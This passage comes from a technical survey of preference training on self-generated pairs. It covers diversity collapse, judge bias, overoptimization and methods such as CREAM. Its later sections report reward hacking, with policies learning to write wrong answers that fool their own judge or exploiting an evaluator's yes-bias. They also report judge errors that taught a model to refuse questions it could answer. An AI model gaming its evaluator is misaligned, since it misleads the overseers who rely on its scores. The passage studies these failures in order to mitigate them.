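Self-NPO did better on aesthetics, Diffusion-NPO did better on ImageReward, and they were practically tied on PickScore. Since Self-NPO uses no preferences, much of the benefit of Diffusion-NPO probably comes from having a weaker second model, whatever made it weaker. Wang and colleagues support this with an experiment in which they blended a model trained with Diffusion-DPO and the same model before that training, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and used the blend for the second prediction. That alone improved the images on all four of their automatic measures. Diffusion-NPO's lead on ImageReward suggests that the reversed labels still help, though they seem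 to help less than the theory of steering away from disliked images would imply.

### Tuning the sampler itself

Developers can also leave the network unchanged and adjust only how the sampler uses it. *D2PO* (Kim, Choi and Han, 2026) tunes the noise levels that the sampler uses and the guidance weight $\omega$ at each level, to get good images in as few as four steps.

Each pair begins with one prompt and one starting noise:

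1. The sampler makes an image with its current settings, in four steps, for example.
2. The same sampler makes another image from the same noise with twice as many steps. This is the winner.
3. The program degrades the first image, for instance by blurring it. This is the loser.
4. A version of the DPO loss adjusts the settings, and the process repeats with the improved sampler.

The winning image is better because the sampler spent more computation on it, not by chance, and no judge is involved. The winner also improves as the settings improve, unlike the output of a fixed teacher.

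The sampler adds no fresh noise, so Kim and colleagues face the same missing probabilities as with flow-matching models. They pretend that an image becomes exponentially less probable the further it is from the one the sampler produces. The DPO loss then needs only distances:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,d(x_w, x_{\text{ref}}) - d(x_w, x_\phi) - d(x_l, x_{\text{ref}}) + d(x_l, x_\phi)\,\big]\Big),$$

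where $x_\phi$ is the image from the current settings, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the one from a slightly older copy of the settings, and $d$ is a distance. The loss falls when the sampler's image moves towards the winner and away from the loser. To measure the distance between two images, the program adds noise to both and compares the network's predictions, which picks up differences in texture as well as layout.

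With four steps on SD 1.5, D2PO achieved an aesthetic score of 5.202, compared with 5.176 for LD3, the strongest earlier method for tuning samplers. It also lowered FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is better), from 17.60 to 15.69. On InstaFlow, a flow-matching model, D2PO achieved an FID of 15.50, compared with 16.85 for evenly spaced steps.

With seven steps, D2PO still had a higher aesthetic score than LD3 (5.326 against 5.276), but its FID was slightly worse (12.71 against 12.41). Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of successful alignment with preferences, with some loss of resemblance to real images. That interpretation is doubtful, because the training used no preferences from people or reward models. The labels reward a closer match to what the same model produces with more steps, so they can bring out quality the model already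 has but can't correct its aesthetic biases.

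## Do the pairs become too alike as training goes on?

Every method for making self-generated pairs needs the policy to keep producing different outputs. But preference training makes some kinds of output more likely and others less likely, so two samples from a later version of the policy may differ less. After several rounds, nearly every answer about basil might recommend a sunny window and dry soil, and the judge would be choosing between phrasings.

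### How training narrows the choice

Preference training aims for a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference model, the multiplication repeats. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer, with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\beta = 0.1$. If every round reached its optimum, the mixture would change as follows.

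| Rounds completed | Worst kind | Middle kind | Best kind | Chance that two samples differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 93% | 14% |

The first round barely affects variety because the best kind of answer starts out rare, but variety falls quickly after that. Real rounds usually stop well short of the optimum, so variety should fall more slowly in practice. In theory, keeping the original model as the reference throughout, as Dong and colleagues do, stops the effects of successive rounds from multiplying.

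The judge's errors don't shrink as the answers become more alike. In the bell-curve model, a judge whose errors vary as much as the answers' quality labels 75% of random pairs correctly, and on average half of the reward margin reflects a real difference in quality. If the variation in quality then falls to a third of its original size, accuracy drops to 60%, and only a tenth of the margin reflects a real difference.

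### How variety changes in practice

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tracked how varied a model's answers were over several rounds of training on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Mistral-7B wrote 50 answers to each problem, and an answer key separated right from wrong. They measured variety in wording, meaning and, for mathematics, the equations used. All three fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect answers. Since the labels came from an answer key, a learned judge's errors can't explain the fall. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds.

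Sampling more answers per question can speed up the loss of variety. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on mathematics problems, also with Mistral-7B and an answer key. Variety fell faster when the policy wrote 50 answers per question than when it wrote 10.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, found that training made outputs less varied even when the reward did not favor any valid answer over another. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The reward was 1 for correctly formatted output and 0 otherwise. In theory, training should have left the relative probabilities of correctly formatted answers unchanged. But in 10,000 samples, the number of different names, cities and occupations averaged 20.4% of the number of valid outputs after offline DPO and only 8.5%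 after online DPO. One possible cause is drift, in which a name that happens to appear often among the chosen answers becomes more probable and so appears even more often in the next batch.

The original model's figure of 24.1% isn't a fair baseline, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and the share of unique names falls as the number of valid outputs grows. The comparison between online and offline DPO is more reliable because nearly all of both models' outputs were valid.

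A policy may already have lost much of its variety before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's variety in meaning each training stage removed or restored.

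| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

These models went through DPO only once, on pairs that mostly came from other models, so the table doesn't show the effect of repeated training on self-generated pairs. Still, it shows that DPO isn't always the main cause of narrowing. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

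Karouzos and colleagues also found that variety in wording often held steady or grew while variety in meaning fell. By one measure, 16 answers to a school mathematics problem contained the equivalent of only 1.3 different answers. Two samples can therefore be worded differently and still give a judge little basis for preferring one.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on scores. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) scored answers on several criteria and measured how often the scores differed within groups of three samples. They differed in 45.4% of groups before training with GRPO and in 10.8% afterward. In the other groups, no pair would have had a winner.

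But the narrowing isn't inevitable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), on some datasets, some models' outputs are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

### A ninefold fall in the score gap

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the pairs changed over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers from each round, so that changes in the policy's own judging wouldn't affect the measurement. The gap between the average chosen and rejected scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the policy's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

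The variation in quality may have fallen much less than ninefold, because the judge also becomes worse at picking the better answer. In the bell-curve model, if quality initially varied as much as the judge's errors did, a 3.5-fold fall in that variation would shrink the gap ninefold. The judge's accuracy on random pairs would drop from 75% to 59%. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers on a five-point scale, so some of the shrinkage may come from good answers' scores bunching near the top.

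Wang and colleagues argue that such pairs eventually stop teaching the policy anything. They prove a bound on the difference between the two gradients in the DPO update:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers, the double bars measure length, and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. If the representations converge and $C$ doesn't grow, the two gradients converge too. Pushing one answer up and the other down then nearly cancels out.

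The proof makes the strong simplifying assumptions that each answer corresponds to exactly one point in a continuous space and that the gradient changes smoothly across that space. The bound also concerns the distance between representations, whereas the experiment measured the angle between them. Finally, a small gradient does not always produce a small step, because many training algorithms rescale gradients.

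Even if the bound holds, it doesn't show that quality has peaked. Two answers can be alike because both are excellent or because both make the same mistake. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, rose from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth, while the gap shrank.

### Pairing answers from different stages of training

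Wang and colleagues' remedy is to stop taking both answers from the same version of the policy. Each round uses 5,000 prompts and works as follows:

1. The current policy and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt. The current policy scores all 14.
2. The current policy's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs turns a copy of the current policy into a temporary "future" model.
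4. The future model writes seven more answers to each prompt, and the current policy scores them. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
5. The current policy, not the future model, trains on the improved pairs with DPO and becomes the policy for the next round.

The rejected answers come from the initial model, so they don't improve along with the policy. The future model supplies chosen answers that are slightly better than those the current policy usually writes.

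Each round of Wang and colleagues' method needs two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. This equalises the number of training runs, but not necessarily the number of answers sampled. If ordinary self-rewarding also used seven answers per prompt, their method generated and scored about 50% more answers in total.

The table lists AlpacaEval 2 win rates by the number of DPO runs completed. The middle column shows a version without the future model.

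| DPO runs | Ordinary self-rewarding | Initial model's answers added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.96% | 5.96% | 5.96% |
| 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% | – |
| 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% | 19.07% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% | – |
| 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% | 29.44% |

The full method had a win rate of 29.44%, almost ten points higher than ordinary self-rewarding at 19.69%. Its answers were about 10% longer, but it still led by eight points when the win rates were controlled for length, 27.94% to 19.92%. Most of the advantage came from using the initial model's answers. For the same number of training runs, the future model added only 0.4 points to the uncontrolled win rate and 2.2 to the length-controlled one.

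Using the initial model's answers helped more as training went on, which supports the idea that shrinking differences were limiting ordinary self-rewarding. It made almost no difference in the first round, when the current policy is still the initial model and using its answers amounts to drawing more samples. The advantage grew to ten points by the third run, as the two models diverged. But old answers may also help because they are reliably worse than new ones, which makes the labels more accurate, much as in delta learning. They may also differ in style, and the policy could be learning to write differently from the initial model.

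The benefit varied widely between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best win rates were 35.9% with the full method and 18.1% with ordinary self-rewarding. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they were 33.7% and 32.9%. The larger model may produce more useful differences by itself, but one model isn't enough to tell.

### Adding noise to the loss

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) also describes a training loop, SPIN, that stagnates. SPIN normally pairs a human-written answer, as the preferred one, with the policy's own answer. After the first round, the probabilities of newly generated answers barely changed from one round to the next and remained far from those of the human answers.

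This is a different problem from the one Wang and colleagues describe. In SPIN, the two answers come from different sources, and Yang and colleagues think they are too easy to tell apart, which leaves little for the loss to correct. That explanation is incomplete because each round starts from its own reference model, so every pair begins with the usual weight of 0.5, however different the answers are. Easy pairs could still lose their weight quickly once training begins.

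The method, DNPO, changes both the labels and the loss. GPT-4o-mini scores the human answer and the policy's answer, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. This matters because about 30% of the policy's answers scored at least as high as the human ones. DNPO then adds noise to the reference model's logits for the rejected answer:

$$z' = z + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \log\sigma = W h + b.$$

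Here $z$ is the original logits, $h$ is the reference model's hidden state, and $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution. A small added layer, with parameters $W$ and $b$, sets the size of the noise. It learns to make the chosen and rejected answers harder to separate, while the policy learns to separate them. A penalty keeps the noise from growing too large.

Suppose the noise lowers the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer by 10. The rejected answer's log-ratio rises by 10, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the pair's starting weight rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The weight can't exceed 1, so the noise can at most double the starting weight. The noise also doesn't make the policy's answers more varied. If two answers are nearly identical in quality, a larger weight adds no information about which is better.

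Yang and colleagues tested the noise separately from the new labels by adding it to each round of SPIN with Zephyr-7B. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Round | SPIN | With fixed noise | With trainable noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 58.7% | 59.2% |

Trainable noise helped in every round, but only by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and fixed noise provided much of that gain in the first two rounds. DNPO's lead looked much larger in direct comparisons of generated answers. In the final round, it won 57.5% of them against SPIN and lost 28.1%. But GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, and it had also labelled the training pairs. In one of the paper's examples of a generated answer that is better than the human-written one, the model reviews a blouse it claims to have bought, while the human writer pointed out that an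 AI can't buy clothes.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make answers differ more. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), this widened the reward margin between chosen and rejected answers while barely changing the average reward. But the answers became less typical of the policy, and too high a temperature made the trained model worse.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, found a similar trade-off in iterative DPO. Lowering the temperature improved the results until the chosen and rejected answers became almost indistinguishable, which made training worse. They argue that mistakes made at a low temperature are the most useful to reject, because the policy is more likely to repeat them.

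Raising the temperature after training doesn't fully restore lost variety. *Vector Policy Optimization* compared a policy trained with GRPO with one trained to keep its answers varied, taking the best of 30 samples from each. On one benchmark, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 raised both scores by about 0.02, so the gap between them stayed near 0.08. On another, the gap narrowed from 0.034 to 0.014. In Lanchantin and colleagues' test with invented people, changing the temperature sharply reduced quality.

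Extra randomness may be more useful in some parts of an answer than in others. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model writes a brief plan before the full answer. When the researchers tuned a model with DPO, using a higher temperature for the plan than for the rest gave better rewards than using equal temperatures, at the same level of variety. For the basil question, this would mean varying whether the answer covers watering or pruning without letting improbable words disrupt the sentences. On another benchmark, separate temperatures made no difference.

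### Choosing pairs for variety

Developers can also preserve variety by how they choose pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, then chooses the most unusual high-scoring answer and rejects the most common low-scoring one. In the test with invented people, all valid answers had the same score, so the method simply favored rare details over common ones. The average share of different names, cities and occupations reached 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for online DPO, and 99.8% of the outputs were valid.

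When quality matters too, this method's added variety comes with some loss of quality. When asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, a model trained with DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than one trained with DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. A looser definition of "high-scoring" gave more variety and lower rewards. These experiments didn't test whether the extra variety would keep pairs informative over many rounds.

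Qin and colleagues came closer to testing this. They kept answers from all earlier rounds, discarded extreme outliers, and then picked answers one at a time to make the selection as varied as possible. The table shows the best of six rounds with 50 new answers per question. Variety here means differences in wording among correct answers.

| Mathematics test | Method | Variety | Correct with one answer | At least one correct in 50 |
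|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 0.309 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | Varied pairs | 0.448 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH | Ordinary | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH | Varied pairs | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

The new method increased variety by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH, a harder test, but accuracy hardly changed. Variety may still be useful for other reasons, such as giving users a real choice of stories.

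Another option is to stop picking a winner when both answers are good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that treat similarly preferred answers as ties. This puts less pressure on the model to drop one good answer in favour of another, but it depends on a judge that can recognise ties.

### Harmless and harmful stops

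Shrinking differences are harmless when they result from removing bad answers. If a policy always solves a problem correctly, a loop with an answer key can't form a pair for it, but none is needed. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's lost variety was of this kind by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On MBPP, a programming test, only 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from eliminating mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, 83% remained, so the policy had mostly lost variety among correct answers.

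Losing correct answers doesn't necessarily harm training either, since a policy needs only one good way to answer most questions. Training suffers when the policy could still improve but its samples no longer show how. The best evidence for this is Wang and colleagues' experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Progress with ordinary self-rewarding had slowed at a win rate below 20%, while the same starting model reached 29% with better-separated pairs and without a stronger judge.

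Not every early plateau has this cause. Qin and colleagues' ordinary policy solved only 18.6% of MATH problems with a single answer, but found a correct answer to 60.6% within 50 attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, but the policy's samples still contained many contrasts between right and wrong answers. Accuracy nonetheless stopped rising within six rounds. The loop reused the same 7,500 training questions in every round, so the plateau may have come from a lack of new questions rather than a lack of different answers.

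## How do a judge's errors build up over repeated rounds?

When a policy's answers become too similar, further rounds may achieve little. A judge's mistakes can do more damage because each round of training builds on the labels from the previous one. The damage depends on whether the mistakes are random, biased in one direction by a fixed amount, or increasingly biased as the judge changes.

### Random errors, fixed bias and growing bias

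An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a judge gives answer $y$ the score

$$\text{score}(y) = q(y) + b\,\ell(y),$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality and $\ell$ is its length, each measured in standard deviations among the policy's answers. If $b = 0.3$, an extra standard deviation of length earns an answer as much as 0.3 standard deviations of real quality. Suppose also that each round of training pushes the policy towards longer answers in proportion to $b$.

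A frozen judge has the same bias toward length every round, so answers get steadily longer. If the policy judges itself, training on the longer winners may also strengthen that bias. If the bias grew by half each round, it would rise from 0.3 to 0.45, then to 0.68, and reach about 1.0 after three rounds, when length would count as much as quality. A judge with purely random errors might favour long answers in one round and short ones in the next, so much of the effect would cancel out.

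The table shows the total push on length. The random column gives the typical size of the push, which could go in either direction.

| Rounds completed | Random push of 0.3 each round | Fixed bias of 0.3 | Bias that starts at 0.3 and grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.2 |

It is harder to tell whether a judge's bias is fixed or growing in real training loops. Answers more than doubled in length in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, but either kind of bias could have caused that.

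Self-judging can also turn random errors into systematic ones. If the judge picks the wrong winner by chance, training makes that answer and similar ones more probable. When the loop uses DPO's implicit reward as the judge, an answer's score rises with its probability relative to the reference model, so the judge can favor those answers in the next round.

### Which errors spread to new prompts

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured how far a judge's mistakes spread beyond the questions it misjudged. They trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. They used GRPO, not DPO, and ran only one round, but the policy still learned from a judge's verdicts on its own samples.

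Errors without a pattern hardly spread to new questions. Yue and Vance built an artificial judge that accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, the judge accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned which mistakes earned a reward. On new questions, the judge accepted 35% to 36% of its wrong answers, about the rate expected by chance.

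A judge's errors about one category of question can spread to questions in that category that weren't used in training. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten most of them.

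A few mistakes by the judge were enough to make Llama refuse most questions about unseen former capitals. In another experiment, Yue and Vance copied a strict judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the questions when the judge accepted all twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them.

The policy also showed a stronger bias than the judge used to train it. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of the time on former states and 5% of the time on present-day states, so the gap more than doubled. If such a policy became the next judge, it might start the next round with a stronger bias than the first judge had, as in the invented example. Yue and Vance didn't run a second round to test this.

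A judge's preference about the form of an answer also spreads to new questions, because form doesn't depend on the question. In all eight runs, training with a judge that rewarded long answers made the model's answers to new questions longer.

These results support the usual advice to worry more about bias than about noise, but in small categories noise can look like bias. If a judge rejected correct answers at random 20% of the time, about one in five categories with twelve correct answers would have four or more of them rejected. A policy could learn those chance rejections as if they were a pattern.

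### Overoptimizing a separate judge

A fixed judge can do increasing harm even if its bias never changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that when a model is trained against a fixed reward model, its score almost always rises, but its true quality improves only for a while and then often starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Errors build up partly because the policy drifts away from the answers that the reward model learned from. Training also favors answers that the reward model overrates, since they are more likely to win. For the basil question, a policy might first learn to give clearer advice, then to add more and more reassurance and detail once the useful improvements run out.

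An obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. They needed a measure of true quality that they could apply to thousands of answers, so they used a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of people. Each round worked as follows:

1. The latest policy, a language model of 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
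2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model, usually of 70 million parameters, learns from these comparisons.
4. The policy trains against the small reward model with reinforcement learning.

Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of this process.

| What they varied | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round only, all rounds, or a sample from all rounds | All rounds |
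| Reward model used to train the policy | Latest only, average score of all, lowest score of all, or a blend of their weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy at the start of each round | Original model, latest policy, or a blend | Original model |

Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at the same distance, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. The small reward model's scores also got closer to the gold model's with each round.

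But new samples alone were not enough. When each round continued from the latest policy, damage from early rounds persisted. The average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model kept learning from new comparisons. Starting from a blend of policies gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original model was the most reliable combination. Even then, progress slowed after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after four.

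This comparison suggests a risk for the loops that Dong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues use, since both continue from the latest policy. The risk may be smaller than it suggests, though, because Wolf and colleagues used tiny reward models and a very weak penalty for drifting, which make overoptimization easier to produce. When they increased the reward model's size to 160 million parameters, gold scores improved, and combining several reward models became almost as good as pooling all the comparisons.

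Correcting a judge's flaws one at a time is less dependable. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge began to write very long replies, repeat earlier parts of the conversation and ask needless questions. After the researchers added a reward based on length, the policy learned other tricks to raise its score. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that wasn't used in training.

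### When the policy judges itself

Each round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment added 1,000 new verdicts from the gold model, whereas a self-judging loop gets none. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the consequences using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged whether its own answers were correct, and trained with DPO to prefer the answers it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou hid the answer key from the model and used it only to measure progress.

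With a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. In a longer, five-round run, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the judge hadn't just become more lenient. The policy had learned to write mistakes that fooled even the original judge. This resembles the fixed-bias case, with a policy that gets better at exploiting the same weakness. The later mistakes were also shorter on average, so a length penalty wouldn't have caught them.

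Other judges made many of the same mistakes. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each one accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model as the policy | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true rate stayed close to its usual size. The inflation therefore came from the judge's labels, not from DPO.

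The experiment is deliberately severe. Zhou required a format that kept the model from reasoning step by step, which held its accuracy near 20%. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a.$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the same model could reason normally, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was nine points. Strong models therefore have little room for this kind of exploitation on familiar problems. For open-ended prompts, nobody knows the equivalent of $a$.

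The decline can also come late in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on its own evaluations first became much better at reasoning. When training continued well after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's answers seemed to exploit the evaluator's tendency to answer yes.

### CREAM: trusting labels less when rankings change

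Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, attribute much of the trouble with self-rewarding to making the judge pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good. DPO treats that choice as certain, and the next model learns from these overconfident labels before making its own.

Their remedy, also called CREAM, uses the previous round's model as a second opinion. They expected real differences in quality to keep the same ranking from round to round, while the order of equally good answers would fluctuate. The first model comes from supervised training on about 3,400 human-written examples. Each round then proceeds as follows:

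1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, at temperature 0.8.
2. It ranks them by implicit reward, measured against the initial model.
3. The previous model ranks the same five answers.
4. The program computes how often the two rankings agree.
5. It pairs the current model's top answer with its bottom one, and trains with a softened version of the DPO loss.

Five answers form ten pairs. Suppose the current model ranks them A, B, C, D, E and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement, is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. CREAM converts it into a consistency rate of $(0.6+1)/2 = 0.8$, which is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree.

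The program averages this rate over all the prompts in the round. If the average is $C$, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{top} \succ \text{bottom}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{bottom} \succ \text{top}).$$

At $C = 1$, the method is ordinary DPO, which always widens the gap between the two answers. At $C = 0.8$, training moves the policy toward an 80% implied chance that the top answer wins, and lowers that chance if it goes above 80%. At $C = 0.5$, training moves the policy toward no preference between the answers.

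The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions about science, everyday reasoning and school mathematics. The scoring uses answer keys, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgments. Round 0 is the model after supervised training.

| Preference rounds | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Llama 3 8B, CREAM | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, CREAM | Llama 2 13B, ordinary | Llama 2 13B, CREAM |
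|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 49.3% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | – | – | – | – |

Ordinary self-rewarding improved Llama 3 for one round, then made it worse by a larger amount each round. Its score on the mathematics questions fell from 78% before preference training to 59% after the fifth round. The Llama 2 models got worse from the start. With CREAM, Llama 3 improved for three rounds and then dropped by only about one point.

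These are some of the clearest measurements of a self-judging loop going wrong, and softening helps a lot. It is less clear whether CREAM works by identifying close pairs, because it averages the consistency rate over a whole round and so softens an obvious pair as much as a doubtful one. Wang and colleagues also tried giving each prompt its own rate, which should have singled out the doubtful pairs, but Llama 3 then scored 82.2% after two rounds instead of 83.4%. They suggest the average is a more stable estimate. A softening level chosen by hand gave 81.3%, so letting the level change between rounds seems to help.

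Wang and colleagues also report an initial consistency rate of 39%, which they call acceptable but which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Any rate below 50% gives the reversed label more weight than the original, so such a round would teach the model to favour the answers it had ranked last. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a rate of 73% between the first two trained models.

An outside judge helped the weaker model much more. With a separate reward model, aided by the tasks' answer keys, Llama 2 7B reached 59.4% after two rounds, nearly nine points above CREAM. With the same setup, Llama 3 reached 82.1%, slightly below CREAM. Wang and colleagues also note that the models' own rankings were never more than about 70% accurate, even with CREAM.

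### Why two successive models can agree and both be wrong

CREAM measures whether a ranking is stable, which is not the same as whether it is right. Suppose the current and previous models both overvalue length by $b$, and each also makes its own random error. Their scores for an answer are

$$q + b\,\ell + n_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q + b\,\ell + n_2.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared bias and leaves $n_1 - n_2$, so comparing the two models can reveal only the errors they don't share.

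A shared bias can make the labels look more reliable. If quality, length and each model's random error vary independently and by equal amounts, two models with no length bias agree on about 67% of random pairs, and each is right on 75%. With a shared length bias of $b = 1$, they agree on 73% because both favor length, but each is right on only 70%.

Successive models are especially likely to share errors, because one is a slightly retrained copy of the other and learned from its labels. CREAM also makes them more alike, because its softer labels change the model less, which should make the rankings change less too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agreement between the second and third models was 92% with CREAM and 46% without it. Some of that increase may come from better judging, but some probably comes from smaller updates.

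Even models from different developers share many errors, which limits how much their agreement shows about whether an answer is correct. Zhou's panel of judges from three model families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote and made the combined judge as strict as the single judges. The combined judge rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former capitals, and the two policies trained with it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the former-capital questions whose answers they had known.

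### Judges that like familiar writing

Language models also tend to overrate text that resembles their own. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) review earlier evidence of this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One study found limited evidence that models prefer their own answers to those of other models and people. Another found that model judges favoured machine-written answers over human ones more than human judges did. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that the problem extends beyond prompted judges to recent reward models. The five strong reward models they tested favoured the styles of particular models, as well as length, overconfidence and agreement with the user.

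In a self-generated pair, both answers come from the policy, so a judge's general bias toward the policy's writing would raise both scores and mostly cancel out. But a bias toward the most typical version of that writing would make the more predictable answer win, and over several rounds it could reduce variety as well as quality. The general bias matters more in loops that compare the policy's answers with human ones, and in evaluations against other models.

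An experiment by Pan and colleagues shows that a model acting as both author and judge can inflate its ratings without any training. GPT-3.5 played both roles. The judge rated a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. The researchers used 23 human-written essays and hired people with humanities backgrounds to rate every version by the same criteria, with three raters per essay.

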